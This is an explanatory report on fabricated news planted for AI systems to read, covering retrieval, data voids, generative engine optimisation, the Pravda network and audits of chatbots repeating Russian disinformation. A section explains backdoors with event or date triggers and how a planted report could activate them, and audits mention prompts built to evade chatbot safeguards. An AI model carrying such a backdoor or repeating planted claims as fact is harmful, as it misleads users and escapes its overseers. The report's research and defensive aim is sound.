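# Fabricated news aimed at language models, and whether it could activate backdoored agents on a chosen date

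## How a web page reaches a language model, and what a backdoor trigger is

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue and answer text from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. So do agents, which can act through tools, for example by browsing, sending messages, trading or running commands. Much of what these systems output about current affairs comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

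Some people, companies and governments now write false or slanted pages mainly for AI systems to read. A planted report is a fabricated news item that someone publishes so that search engines or AI systems will pick it up. LLM grooming is publishing large amounts of slanted or false text in the hope that language models will absorb or retrieve it, as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of news sites appears to do. A chatbot that picks up such a page gives a wrong answer, while an agent may take a wrong action. The most worrying case is an agent with a hidden rule to take a certain action when it reads a certain piece of news. The effect of these pages depends on how they reach a model and how long that takes.

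### Retrieval and training

A page can reach a model while the model is answering a question, or months earlier, while a developer is building the model.

Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to read. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical design. One model breaks the question into several simpler search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each query, and another model writes an answer from those pages, with citations. Google's AI answers work in much the same way, according to a guide for website owners that Google (2026) released on 15 May. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds also sets off searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The answer draws on the pages that the ordinary Search ranking returns. A page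 must already be in Google's index for the AI features to show it.

A new page passes through five stages. A crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages) finds it, the search engine adds it to the index, the ranking system places it among its competitors for a query, the model reads it, and the model either uses it in an answer or leaves it out. A planted report can fail at any stage, but no stage has to take long. OpenAI, which runs a dedicated crawler for ChatGPT's search results, tells site owners that its search systems need about 24 hours to adjust when a site changes its crawling permissions. This figure doesn't cover new pages, but it gives some idea of the time scale. ChatGPT can also open a page directly in response to a user's question, with hardly any delay.

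Training data is the text from which a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, are learned. OpenAI gathers it with a different crawler, GPTBot, but may use a single crawl for both purposes where a site allows both. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* lists similar training crawlers at Anthropic and Meta. To use a page for training, the developer archives it, removes duplicates, spam and poor text from the archive, trains a model on what remains, tests the model and releases it. This takes months, and the released model's weights then stay the same until the developer trains again.

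Training data is a nearly useless route for someone who wants a false claim to take effect on a particular date. The publisher does not know which crawl the developer will use, whether filters will drop the page, whether one page among billions will leave any trace in the weights, or when the model will be released. Even if the model learns the claim, it will carry it for as long as the model is in use, not just on the chosen date. With retrieval, the publisher chooses when the page goes up and can expect any effect within a day or so. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that manipulating what models retrieve works immediately on the live web and does not change the model itself.

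### The hot-dog championship

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, showed that a single article on a personal website could change AI answers through retrieval. Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation, had told him that people were steering AI answers by publishing articles on their own websites. Germain tested this and described the test in an interview, Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He posted an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with few visitors. It gave the results of a supposedly recent contest in South Dakota that never took place. Germain ranked himself first, followed by invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact to people who asked about it.

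The page got through all five stages. Ranking would normally have stopped it, but here it had no competition. Gizmodo noted in *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* that search interest in the subject was a flat line, which made the subject easy to dominate. Germain contrasted this with a question about Plato's main ideas, where countless sources agree and AI tools do well. He advised against relying on AI tools for anything brand-new or time-sensitive, such as news.

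A second article, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, also worked. Kendra Pierre-Louis, the interviewer, searched for the subject during the conversation, and Google's AI summary described two of the made-up officers in some detail. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to claim the hot-dog title with a rival article, but the AI tool still named Germain as champion. Germain attributed this to his own BBC story and several blog posts, which had by then repeated the original ranking. If he is right, the BBC story helped reinforce the claim even though it called it untrue.

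This was a stunt, not a controlled experiment. It covered two joke topics, and the questions closely matched the titles of the planted pages. Claude did not repeat the hot-dog story, according to the account that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced. Still, the test shows that a chatbot can repeat a false story within a day of its appearing on a single page of an obscure site.

The effect appeared within 24 hours, which points to retrieval, because developers do not retrain and release a model overnight in response to one new blog post. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) therefore misclassifies the episode as training-data poisoning. If an answer relies on a retrieved page, the search company can fix the problem by dropping the page from its results, but deleting a page does not change models that have already learned the claim from it.

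### Data voids

The hot-dog question is an example of a data void, a search topic with little or no reliable material, so that whatever someone has published fills the results. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine, coined the term. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the available relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". The paper's simplest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Search engines reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the front page was mostly filler that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town. Almost nobody searched for it, and someone with an agenda could have reached that front page with modest effort. The front page matters most because fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the next page.

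Search engines of that period made matters worse by always trying to return something. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that they never indicated when there was too little information on a subject. A chatbot that writes a fluent paragraph from a single source has the same fault, but it is harder to notice there than in a list of ten poor links.

A void can go unnoticed for years until news breaks. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small place in Texas, before 5 November 2017, when a gunman opened fire in a Baptist church there. Within hours, a group of people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town, and then the gunman's name, to "Antifa", the loose left-wing anti-fascist movement. They chose those sites because search engines elevated posts from them when there was nothing else to show, according to the researchers quoted in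 Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019). The campaign reached the front page of search results and the automatic search suggestions. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the Antifa claim to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution and showed only the claim.

In the later edition of their report, Golebiewski and boyd list breaking news as one of five types of data void. Manipulators exploit this type in the hours before reporters, who are hurrying to cover the same subject, fill it with legitimate coverage.

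With an invented event, the timing is different and probably worse, because no reporters are on their way to cover it. The void lasts until someone notices the false claim and rebuts it. This wait, the correction time, could be anything from minutes to months. However, a supposed catastrophe that no major newspaper mentions is suspicious, at least to a reader who thinks to check.

The same pattern appears with chatbots. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) compared their answers about well-covered and thinly covered events in the war in Ukraine. All the leading chatbots except the Chinese model DeepSeek identified the massacre in Bucha, which the world's press had documented at length, as a Russian atrocity. For the thinly covered case, Russian state media had invented a Danish F-16 instructor pilot, "Jepp Hansen", and reported that he was killed in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi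 Rih in January 2025. Until then, the name had led only to an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant. Several chatbots repeated the pilot's death as fact, although Denmark's military denied that any such instructor existed.

### Search poisoning and generative engine optimisation

People were exploiting fresh news in search results well before chatbots. SEO (search engine optimisation) poisoning means manipulating search rankings so that false or malicious pages appear near the top. In *deSEO*, John, Yu and colleagues analysed one such campaign, in which attackers broke into legitimate websites and filled them with fake pages on popular search terms to spread malicious software. The campaign affected more than 5,000 web domains and drew over 81,000 user visits.

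Moore, Leontiadis and Christin (2011), in *Fashion Crimes*, measured the practice more broadly. They ran automated searches on trending terms for nine months and tracked malicious software in the results for the last three. They found it for 1,232 of 6,946 trending terms (18%), though only 0.08% of all results were malicious. Malicious results appeared at some point for 38% of terms that peaked below 1,000 searches a day, compared with 6.2% of terms that peaked above 100,000. At a typical moment, Google's blacklist had not yet flagged about a third of the infected results for trending terms, compared with 7% for terms that were always popular. Moore and colleagues called the first moments after a story breaks a window of opportunity for attackers, much as Golebiewski and boyd did seven years later.

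Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, is the commercial practice of making content more likely to be retrieved or cited by AI answer systems. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the name in 2023. They assembled 10,000 queries, gave a model the top five Google results for each, and had another model rewrite one of the five pages in various styles. Their simplest measure of a page's visibility was its share of the answer:

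visibility = words in the sentences that cite the page ÷ words in all the sentences of the answer

A refined version gives more weight to sentences near the start. The best rewrites raised visibility by up to 40%, and by up to 37% on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service. These gains apply to pages already among the five that the model reads. They show that wording affects how much of a page ends up in an answer, but they don't measure whether an unknown page gets retrieved. The answering model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

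GEO is mostly ordinary marketing. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the business and cites a projection that it will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034. But its methods can also be used for dishonest content. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) divides earlier research into work on legitimate visibility and work on adversarial manipulation, and notes that both alter a page's text. Google says many GEO "hacks" do nothing, though it has an obvious interest in discouraging GEO. It also treats mass-producing pages to manipulate AI answers as spam, but that rule may not cover a single false article like Germain's.

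### Backdoors and triggers

So far the model has been an ordinary one that relies on a bad source. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model or agent behave in a chosen way only when a certain condition, called the trigger, is met. Someone who can tamper with the training data or the training process may be able to insert a backdoor, and researchers have done so in experiments.

A toy example is an agent that manages an office calendar. It books rooms and sends invitations correctly, but it has a hidden rule to write every meeting title in capital letters once the town hall clock has stopped. Someone who tests the agent for a month while the clock is running will find nothing wrong, because the rule has no effect until the clock stops.

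The trigger could instead have been a nonsense phrase in an email, an unusual combination of words, or a date. With a phrase trigger, somebody has to get the phrase in front of each agent. A date trigger needs no message, but the agent needs a reliable way to tell the date, and whoever built the trigger has to fix the day in advance. An event trigger doesn't require fixing the day in advance, and any agent that follows the news could come across the event by itself.

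But the calendar agent can't see the town hall. It reads only web pages, emails and search results, so whatever its designer intended, the rule can respond only to text reporting that the clock has stopped. A false report can contain exactly the same words as a true one. The rule enters the model through training, which is slow and can't be scheduled, while the news reaches it through retrieval, which works within about a day. Someone other than the backdoor's builder could publish the report, but they would have to know or guess the trigger.

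In the toy case, a false report of an event can activate a backdoor triggered by that event, provided that the agent retrieves the report and reads nothing that contradicts it. But real agents may consult several sources, and training may have given the backdoor a narrower or looser condition than its maker intended. With many agents, it is also uncertain whether they would all come across the same report at about the same time.

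## The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy pro-Kremlin news, machine-translate it and republish it continuously. "Pravda" is Russian for "truth", and the sites are unrelated to the Russian news outlets named Pravda. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, coined the term "LLM grooming" for what it believes the network is doing. The sites' output is fairly easy to count, but their purpose and their effect on AI systems are much harder to establish.

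### How VIGINUM found the sites

In 2023, VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation campaigns, began investigating a single site aimed at French readers. By following shared server addresses, page templates and icons, its analysts found a network of at least 193 sites, which VIGINUM made public in *Portal Kombat* (February 2024). The largest group consists of 147 sites named after Russian and Ukrainian towns. Some of these sites date from 2013, and much of what they publish is harmless local news. Another 41 sites, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine, appeared in 2022 after the full-scale invasion. The remaining five, the first to use the Pravda name, opened in the summer of 2023 for readers in Western countries that supported Ukraine.

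None of these sites does any reporting. Software copies material from pro-Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram, Russian news agencies such as TASS and the websites of local institutions. It also translates this material for foreign readers, often badly. One French article called Catherine Colonna, a former French foreign minister, "The Column". The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in under three months, about 1,700 a day.

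VIGINUM attributed the network to Tigerweb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and the EU imposed sanctions on the company and its founder in 2025. The network has continued to operate despite the publicity and sanctions. A few weeks after the French report, *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024), from the European Digital Media Observatory, found that the network had expanded significantly. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, gives the most recent figures: more than 150 websites and more than 80 languages.

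### Output and readers

The best-known figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year. It comes from American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), and it is a rough extrapolation. The Project's researchers picked ten of the network's 97 distinct sites at random, counted what each published in 48 hours, and scaled up:

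articles per 48 hours ≈ 213.4 per site × 97 sites ≈ 20,700

The Project printed a slightly lower total, 20,273, a negligible difference. The small sample is a bigger limitation. In 48 hours, the site for Guinea-Bissau published three articles and the Serbian-language site published 1,112, over half of the sample's articles. The sample also missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The Project therefore thought its estimate was probably too low.

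Other organisations have since quoted the 3.6 million as the network's output in 2024, although the researchers counted in January and February 2025. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* reported in April 2025 that CheckFirst, a Finnish company, had collected 3.7 million articles through the sites' own data interface, dating back to the summer of 2023. This fuller count left out some sites for Ukrainian cities, but it still makes an output of 3.6 million in 2024 alone unlikely.

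The estimate is better supported as a rate for 2025. In November of that year, *Link by link* (2025), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, put the total at about 6 million articles from roughly 90 sites, with a new article every few seconds. If the two totals cover much the same sites, the network added around 10,000 articles a day between the two counts, which is close to the Project's rate and about six times what VIGINUM saw in 2023.

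Most of the network's articles are repeats, so the number of distinct stories must be far smaller than the number of articles. In *History of the expansion of the Russian Pravda network in Spain* (2025), the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es compared the network's page for Spain with its general Spanish-language page. It found that 92.6% of the articles on the Spain page also appeared on the general one, with the same text and source.

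The sites get few visits. The US site, the busiest that the American Sunlight Project mentions, had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Its 12 working X accounts all followed one another and had few other followers. The older European sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, which is still very few for sites publishing hundreds of articles a day.

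ISD found 919 outside websites that had linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025, and examined one page from each of the 303 that publish in English. Of these pages, 81% treated the Pravda article as a credible source and only 3% explained that it belonged to a Russia-aligned operation. The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes all linked to the network without a warning. Search engines treat a link as a sign of trust even when the linking page refutes the article, so critics who link to the network can also raise its search ranking. The BBC's exposure of its own reporter's hot-dog hoax may have had a similar effect.

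VIGINUM had already seen the sites rank well in data voids. The French site could reach the top of Google results for narrow queries about current events, though it didn't appear among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine". A chatbot that splits a question into several specific searches may well send such narrow queries.

### Were machines the intended audience?

The American Sunlight Project considered three motives and said they could all apply. The operators might want language models to absorb the material, which is called LLM grooming. They might want to saturate the internet so that more people see the material. Or they might want people to see the same claim in several places, because repetition makes a claim seem truer.

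The Project judged that machines were the most likely audience, mainly because the sites were so hard for people to use. They had no search function, scrolling often failed, pictures overlapped, and machine translation left errors such as "BRIKS" for the BRICS group of countries. Nobody seemed to be trying to build a following. Russian propagandists do spend money on reaching people when they want to, as the polished website of RT, the state broadcaster, shows. A network of barely usable sites with thousands of near-identical pages, each at its own address, looks better suited to web crawlers than to human readers. The Project also pointed to VIGINUM's evidence of search optimisation, and to the launch of the Pravda sites in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

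This is a reasonable inference, but some of the evidence for it is weak. The timing is weak evidence because similar sites were being built before ChatGPT existed. VIGINUM found that the Pravda sites closely resembled sites built for Ukrainian cities from April 2022, and that both groups copied from the same kinds of source. Search optimisation also helps pages reach human searchers. The sites may be shoddy only because the operation has a small budget. A contractor might also produce shoddy sites if the client counted articles without looking at them.

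There are also motives that don't involve AI. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) describes the copying and translation as a way to reach a wider audience and get around sanctions. When European providers block RT, copies of its articles remain available on unfamiliar domains. Elections are another possible motive, since the operators released a batch of new domains in April 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections.

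At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia and became a propagandist there, said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". According to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, Dougan runs a network of about 300 websites that is separate from the Pravda network. His remark shows that someone in Russian propaganda had the idea of influencing AI this way and recommended it to officials, but it doesn't show that Tigerweb built its sites for that purpose.

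Organisations have nonetheless made the claim more confidently over time. The American Sunlight Project wrote in February 2025 that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. In March, NewsGuard wrote that it had confirmed that the network's purpose was to affect AI models, and by April 2026 DFRLab was calling this almost certain. None of them cited an internal document or a statement from the operators. The volume of material the network publishes is certain, but LLM grooming is one of several plausible motives for it. The motive makes no difference to the effect on a chatbot, however, because crawlers collect pages regardless of why they were published.

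### NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) was the first large test of that effect. It covered ten products: ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat, Inflection's Pi and You.com's Smart Assistant. All are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

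NewsGuard's analysts chose 15 false claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. One was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. They put each claim to each chatbot in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asked neutrally whether the claim was true, a "leading" prompt assumed it was true and asked for details, and a "malign" prompt was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. That made 45 prompts per chatbot and 450 answers in all.

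| Outcome | Share of answers | Number (of 450) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 151 |
| Gave no real answer | 18.22% | 82 |
| Debunked the claim | 48.22% | 217 |

All ten chatbots repeated at least one of the claims. When asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, six gave reasons for a ban that never happened. The app had never been available in Ukraine. Four said, citing Pravda articles, that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, an event known only from a staged video.

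The 33% figure does not measure how often an ordinary user would have received Russian disinformation, because NewsGuard selected claims it already knew to be false and in circulation, and a third of its prompts came from someone posing as a propagandist. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim with a caveat urging caution.

The figure also doesn't measure the Pravda network's influence. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims, and some of those answers debunked the claim while listing the articles as sources. So at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots didn't cite sources and may have used Pravda pages without showing it. But the network only copies claims from other sources, so a chatbot could have found the same claim at its origin. NewsGuard acknowledged this when it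 warned that blocking every Pravda domain would leave the original sources in place. A later academic audit challenged NewsGuard's explanation that the network had flooded the chatbots' sources.

The audit does show that chatbots were retrieving Pravda pages in early 2025. Seven of the eight chatbots that cited sources cited the network, and together they cited 92 different articles, some only weeks old.

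### Archived pages and learned pages

Retrieval explains the citations NewsGuard found, but the concern over LLM grooming is mostly about training data, where a false claim is much harder to remove. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, looked for Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a free public web archive that many developers use as raw material for training. Each monthly release contains roughly 2 billion items.

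The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap, a file that lists its pages and makes them easy for crawlers to collect. Most ordinary news sites have one too, so it is poor evidence of a plan to reach AI developers.

Forty thousand pages is a lot for a site with almost no readers, but it would be only one page in 50,000 of a single monthly release, and a still smaller share of the whole archive. DFRLab argues that the concentration will matter on subjects where Russia publishes heavily and others don't, particularly in languages with less training data. That is plausible, but it remains a prediction. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, but the researchers had designed those documents to implant one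 specific behaviour, whereas Pravda articles are ordinary propaganda.

To test whether a model had learned such pages, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and has not yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article. If it produced the rest almost word for word, the article was very probably in its training data, perhaps many times.

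The test could not provide useful evidence about Pravda because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, and most Pravda articles are newer than that. The growth in Common Crawl began even later, in November 2024. DFRLab chose this model because developers release few base models of that size, and DFRLab found none recent enough for a proper test.

The researchers then tried older propaganda. An RT article from January 2023 repeating the false story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine appeared at least 17 times in Common Crawl that year, and Llama reproduced it almost verbatim. They also tried Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023, but the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any of its content.

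The Doppelgänger result is the more informative of the two for judging Pravda. The archive held many Doppelgänger pages from before the cut-off, but the model still didn't produce them. Meta removes duplicates and scores pages for quality before training, and either step could have excluded them. A count of archived pages therefore measures what a developer could have used, which may be far more than the model learned. Pravda pages are full of duplicates and translation errors, so the same filters seem likely to remove them, although smaller developers may filter less strictly.

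A model can learn a claim from many paraphrases without being able to recite any of them, so failing to reproduce the text in this test doesn't prove that Doppelgänger had no effect on the model. A model that can recite the RT article also may not assert the article's claims when someone asks about biological weapons.

### Timing

The Pravda network publishes at all hours. In 2023 VIGINUM found that the network's French Telegram channel had posted at least once in every hour of the day, with fewer posts in the hours after midnight. DFRLab found the same pattern across the sites, with surges around major news. The French pages surged in February 2024, when politicians were discussing whether to send French troops to Ukraine, and again that August, when French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of Telegram.

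The blackout in Spain on 28 April 2025 shows how closely the sites follow events. The power failed at about 12:30. At 12:52 the Telegram channel TSA Noticias posted a short alert, and at 12:53 the Pravda page for Spain carried the identical text. Posting peaked at 14:40. By then the pages were suggesting a cyberattack and reporting blackouts in countries that still had power. They also shared an invented statement in which the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, blamed Russia. According to Maldita.es, this hoax had begun circulating 23 minutes after the power cut. The network's software quickly copied posts from channels that were already reacting to the news, and there was no sign of advance preparation.

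An episode in February 2026 comes closer to a planted report. The website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, published a story that Zelensky had told Belgium's prime minister in a call that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it had probably never happened. On 3 February, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels spread the story in about a dozen languages. The story was politically useful because it made Ukraine look beaten during peace talks. The episode shows that the network will spread a false report that first appeared elsewhere.

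Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election, an obvious date to target. The assistants did not cite sources linked to hostile states more often as the vote approached, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations of those sources. The researchers attributed most of the exposure to how the assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. No investigation so far has found the network timing an article to make an AI system act.

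## Audits that ask whether flooding or missing coverage explains the results

NewsGuard blamed the false answers in its March 2025 audit on grooming, meaning that the Pravda network had published so much that the chatbots picked up its claims. But a chatbot can also cite a Pravda page because its search found nothing better. If flooding is the cause, AI companies should find and block the network's sites. If the cause is missing coverage, another bad source could fill the gap after one network is blocked, so it would help more if reliable publishers covered the subject.

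If flooding works, planted claims should turn up in answers to many kinds of question, including broad ones about the war in Ukraine, because the network constantly publishes on those subjects. If data voids are responsible, the claims should appear only where reliable coverage is missing.

### Thirteen questions in two cities

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested these predictions for the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using the ordinary web versions with default settings. Location and chance can both change an answer, so they ran four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern:

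13 questions × 4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 instances = 416 answers

Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit, including the one about Zelensky banning Truth Social. Three were broad questions about claims that major news organisations had often debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five asked about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, for example, whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

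Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 false answers must have had some other basis. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to Pravda, which suggests the same thing. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links and Grok-2 the other six.

As the data void explanation predicts, none of the 34 links to Pravda appeared in answers to the broad questions. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 and the questions modelled on Pravda stories produced 20. Most of the answers with these links, 30 in all, didn't support the claim. Ten of the 30 described conflicting reports, ten called the claim unverified and nine connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns, but only one said that the Pravda site itself was known for disinformation.

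The pattern is weaker evidence than 416 answers would suggest. The 34 links come from only five pairings of a chatbot with a question. Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight runs of three questions and in four runs of another, and Grok-2 did so in six runs of the question about the burned Trump effigy. Eight runs of one question on one chatbot are not eight independent tests. There were 52 pairings in total, 40 of them with narrow questions, so a random draw of five pairings would contain only narrow ones with probability

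(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (52 × 51 × 50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.25

On this count, chance alone would produce the pattern about a quarter of the time. The researchers' regression found a statistically significant effect for the questions modelled on Pravda stories, but it counted each of the 416 answers as an observation. Five of the ten narrow questions produced no Pravda links from any chatbot, so obscurity alone was not enough to produce one.

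By grooming, Alyukov and colleagues mainly mean influencing models through their training data, and links are also poor evidence about that. The low share of false answers is better evidence, but April 2025 was early to look for an effect because the surge in archived Pravda pages that DFRLab found had begun only about five months earlier.

### The objections to NewsGuard

Alyukov and colleagues criticized NewsGuard's 33% figure. They said NewsGuard had not released all its prompts or its coding scheme, and that it relied on obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. They also said it counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that simply repeated it.

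The first and third complaints seem right, and they make the 33% figure hard to compare with anything else. The second matters less, because obscure questions are a good way to test how chatbots behave when reliable coverage is thin.

Alena Radina, a media researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot and described the results in a 2025 article for the university. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Radina described the test as anecdotal, but the links show that fact-checkers had filled these voids by November 2025. NewsGuard's own publicity may have helped fill them. Repeating an old audit with the same questions may therefore produce better answers even if the chatbots are no better at handling new voids.

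The Harvard audit has limits, most of which Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge. It covered a small set of claims on a single day, and the models are now old. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some false answers were hallucinations, made up without any source. They thought this unlikely because several chatbots gave the same false answers and none invented web addresses.

The choice of English probably matters more. Sadeghi cites tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research centre in which chatbots were particularly prone to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, where fewer reliable sources compete with them. More recent evidence comes from Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, which asks models the same political questions in several languages. In September 2026, Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98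 answers in Russian and for none of the 98 matching answers in English. Because Russian is a widely used language, an abundance of state media may explain this result as much as a shortage of other sources. In either case, an audit in English alone is likely to understate the problem.

### Russian state media without the Pravda network

Twelve days after the Harvard audit came out, ISD published *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), which looked for Russian state sources of every kind in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. It covered five subjects: NATO, peace talks, military recruitment in Ukraine, Ukrainian refugees and war crimes. Each subject had a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded material for a fixed opinion. Putting every question to the four chatbots in five languages produced 300 answers, 100 for each wording.

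Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of those to biased questions and 24% of those to malicious ones, and in about 18% of answers overall. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network, so most of the state material must have reached the chatbots some other way, such as directly from RT and Sputnik or through sites that repost their articles. ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani site's repost of one RT article in answer to malicious questions in Italian, Spanish and German.

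These percentages count sources, not errors, so they include answers that quote the Russian foreign ministry to report Russia's position. The effect of wording is also less surprising than it looks. One of the malicious questions asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. A chatbot that searches for that will mostly find people who allege it, because reliable coverage of such a narrow topic is scarce, even though reliable reporting on Ukrainian refugees in general is plentiful.

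That doesn't account for the 11% on neutral questions, which were about some of the most heavily reported subjects in the world. ISD suggests that data voids may explain why some subjects drew more state sources than others. Nearly a quarter of answers on recruitment cited them, while questions about refugees drew the fewest. This is possible, but a search engine might also return RT alongside Reuters because RT is a large outlet that writes constantly about the war. In that case neither explanation fits well, because there is no void and the Pravda network's flood of copies plays almost no part. ISD concluded that researchers have too little access to data to assess whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

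### Questions chosen because coverage was missing

A year later, Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined data voids directly. The Index, a non-profit that studies disinformation, built its questions from topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and that mainstream outlets barely cover or ignore. It tested two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims.

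Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, including answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned the reader about it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and flagged or contradicted it in 60%, while Mistral presented it as true in 48% and flagged or contradicted it in 20%. The table below shows these results as approximate shares of all 128 answers, with the remainder in the third row.

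| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, with a warning or rebuttal | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it, without judging it either way | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

The two models were about equally likely to pick up the claim, but Claude was much more likely to warn the reader that something was wrong with it. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a similar gap in a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language, which tested sixty models on Russian propaganda narratives. Anthropic's models ranked highest, and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. An Anthropic model did the grading, which is a reason for some caution about the top places, although disinformation experts had validated it as a grader.

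The Index also found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. The Index therefore had to infer Claude's sources from the text of its answers. Researchers who only count links, as ISD did, may miss some of what a model has read. A model can also read a bad source without relying on it. Claude read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral did, but drew its answers from fewer state-linked ones.

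### One village, four kinds of answer

One of the Index's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. In July 2026, Russia's defence ministry said its troops had "liberated" the village, and state media repeated this. Mainstream outlets didn't report a takeover, which the Index says is because none happened. The lack of independent confirmation can't prove that by itself, but it is a good reason not to treat Russia's claim as settled.

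Claude attributed the claim to the ministry. It added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it couldn't find confirmation from Ukrainian officials or independent monitors such as the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank that tracks the front line.

The Index asked Mistral the same question eight times. The wording changed each time, and the answers fell into four groups:

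- Some answers found no evidence for the claim, and pointed out that the Institute for the Study of War did not list Volnoye among recently captured settlements.
- Some reported the claim as Russia's, and warned that Russia sometimes exaggerates its gains.
- Some reported it as Russia's and left it there.
- Some stated as fact that Russia had taken the village.

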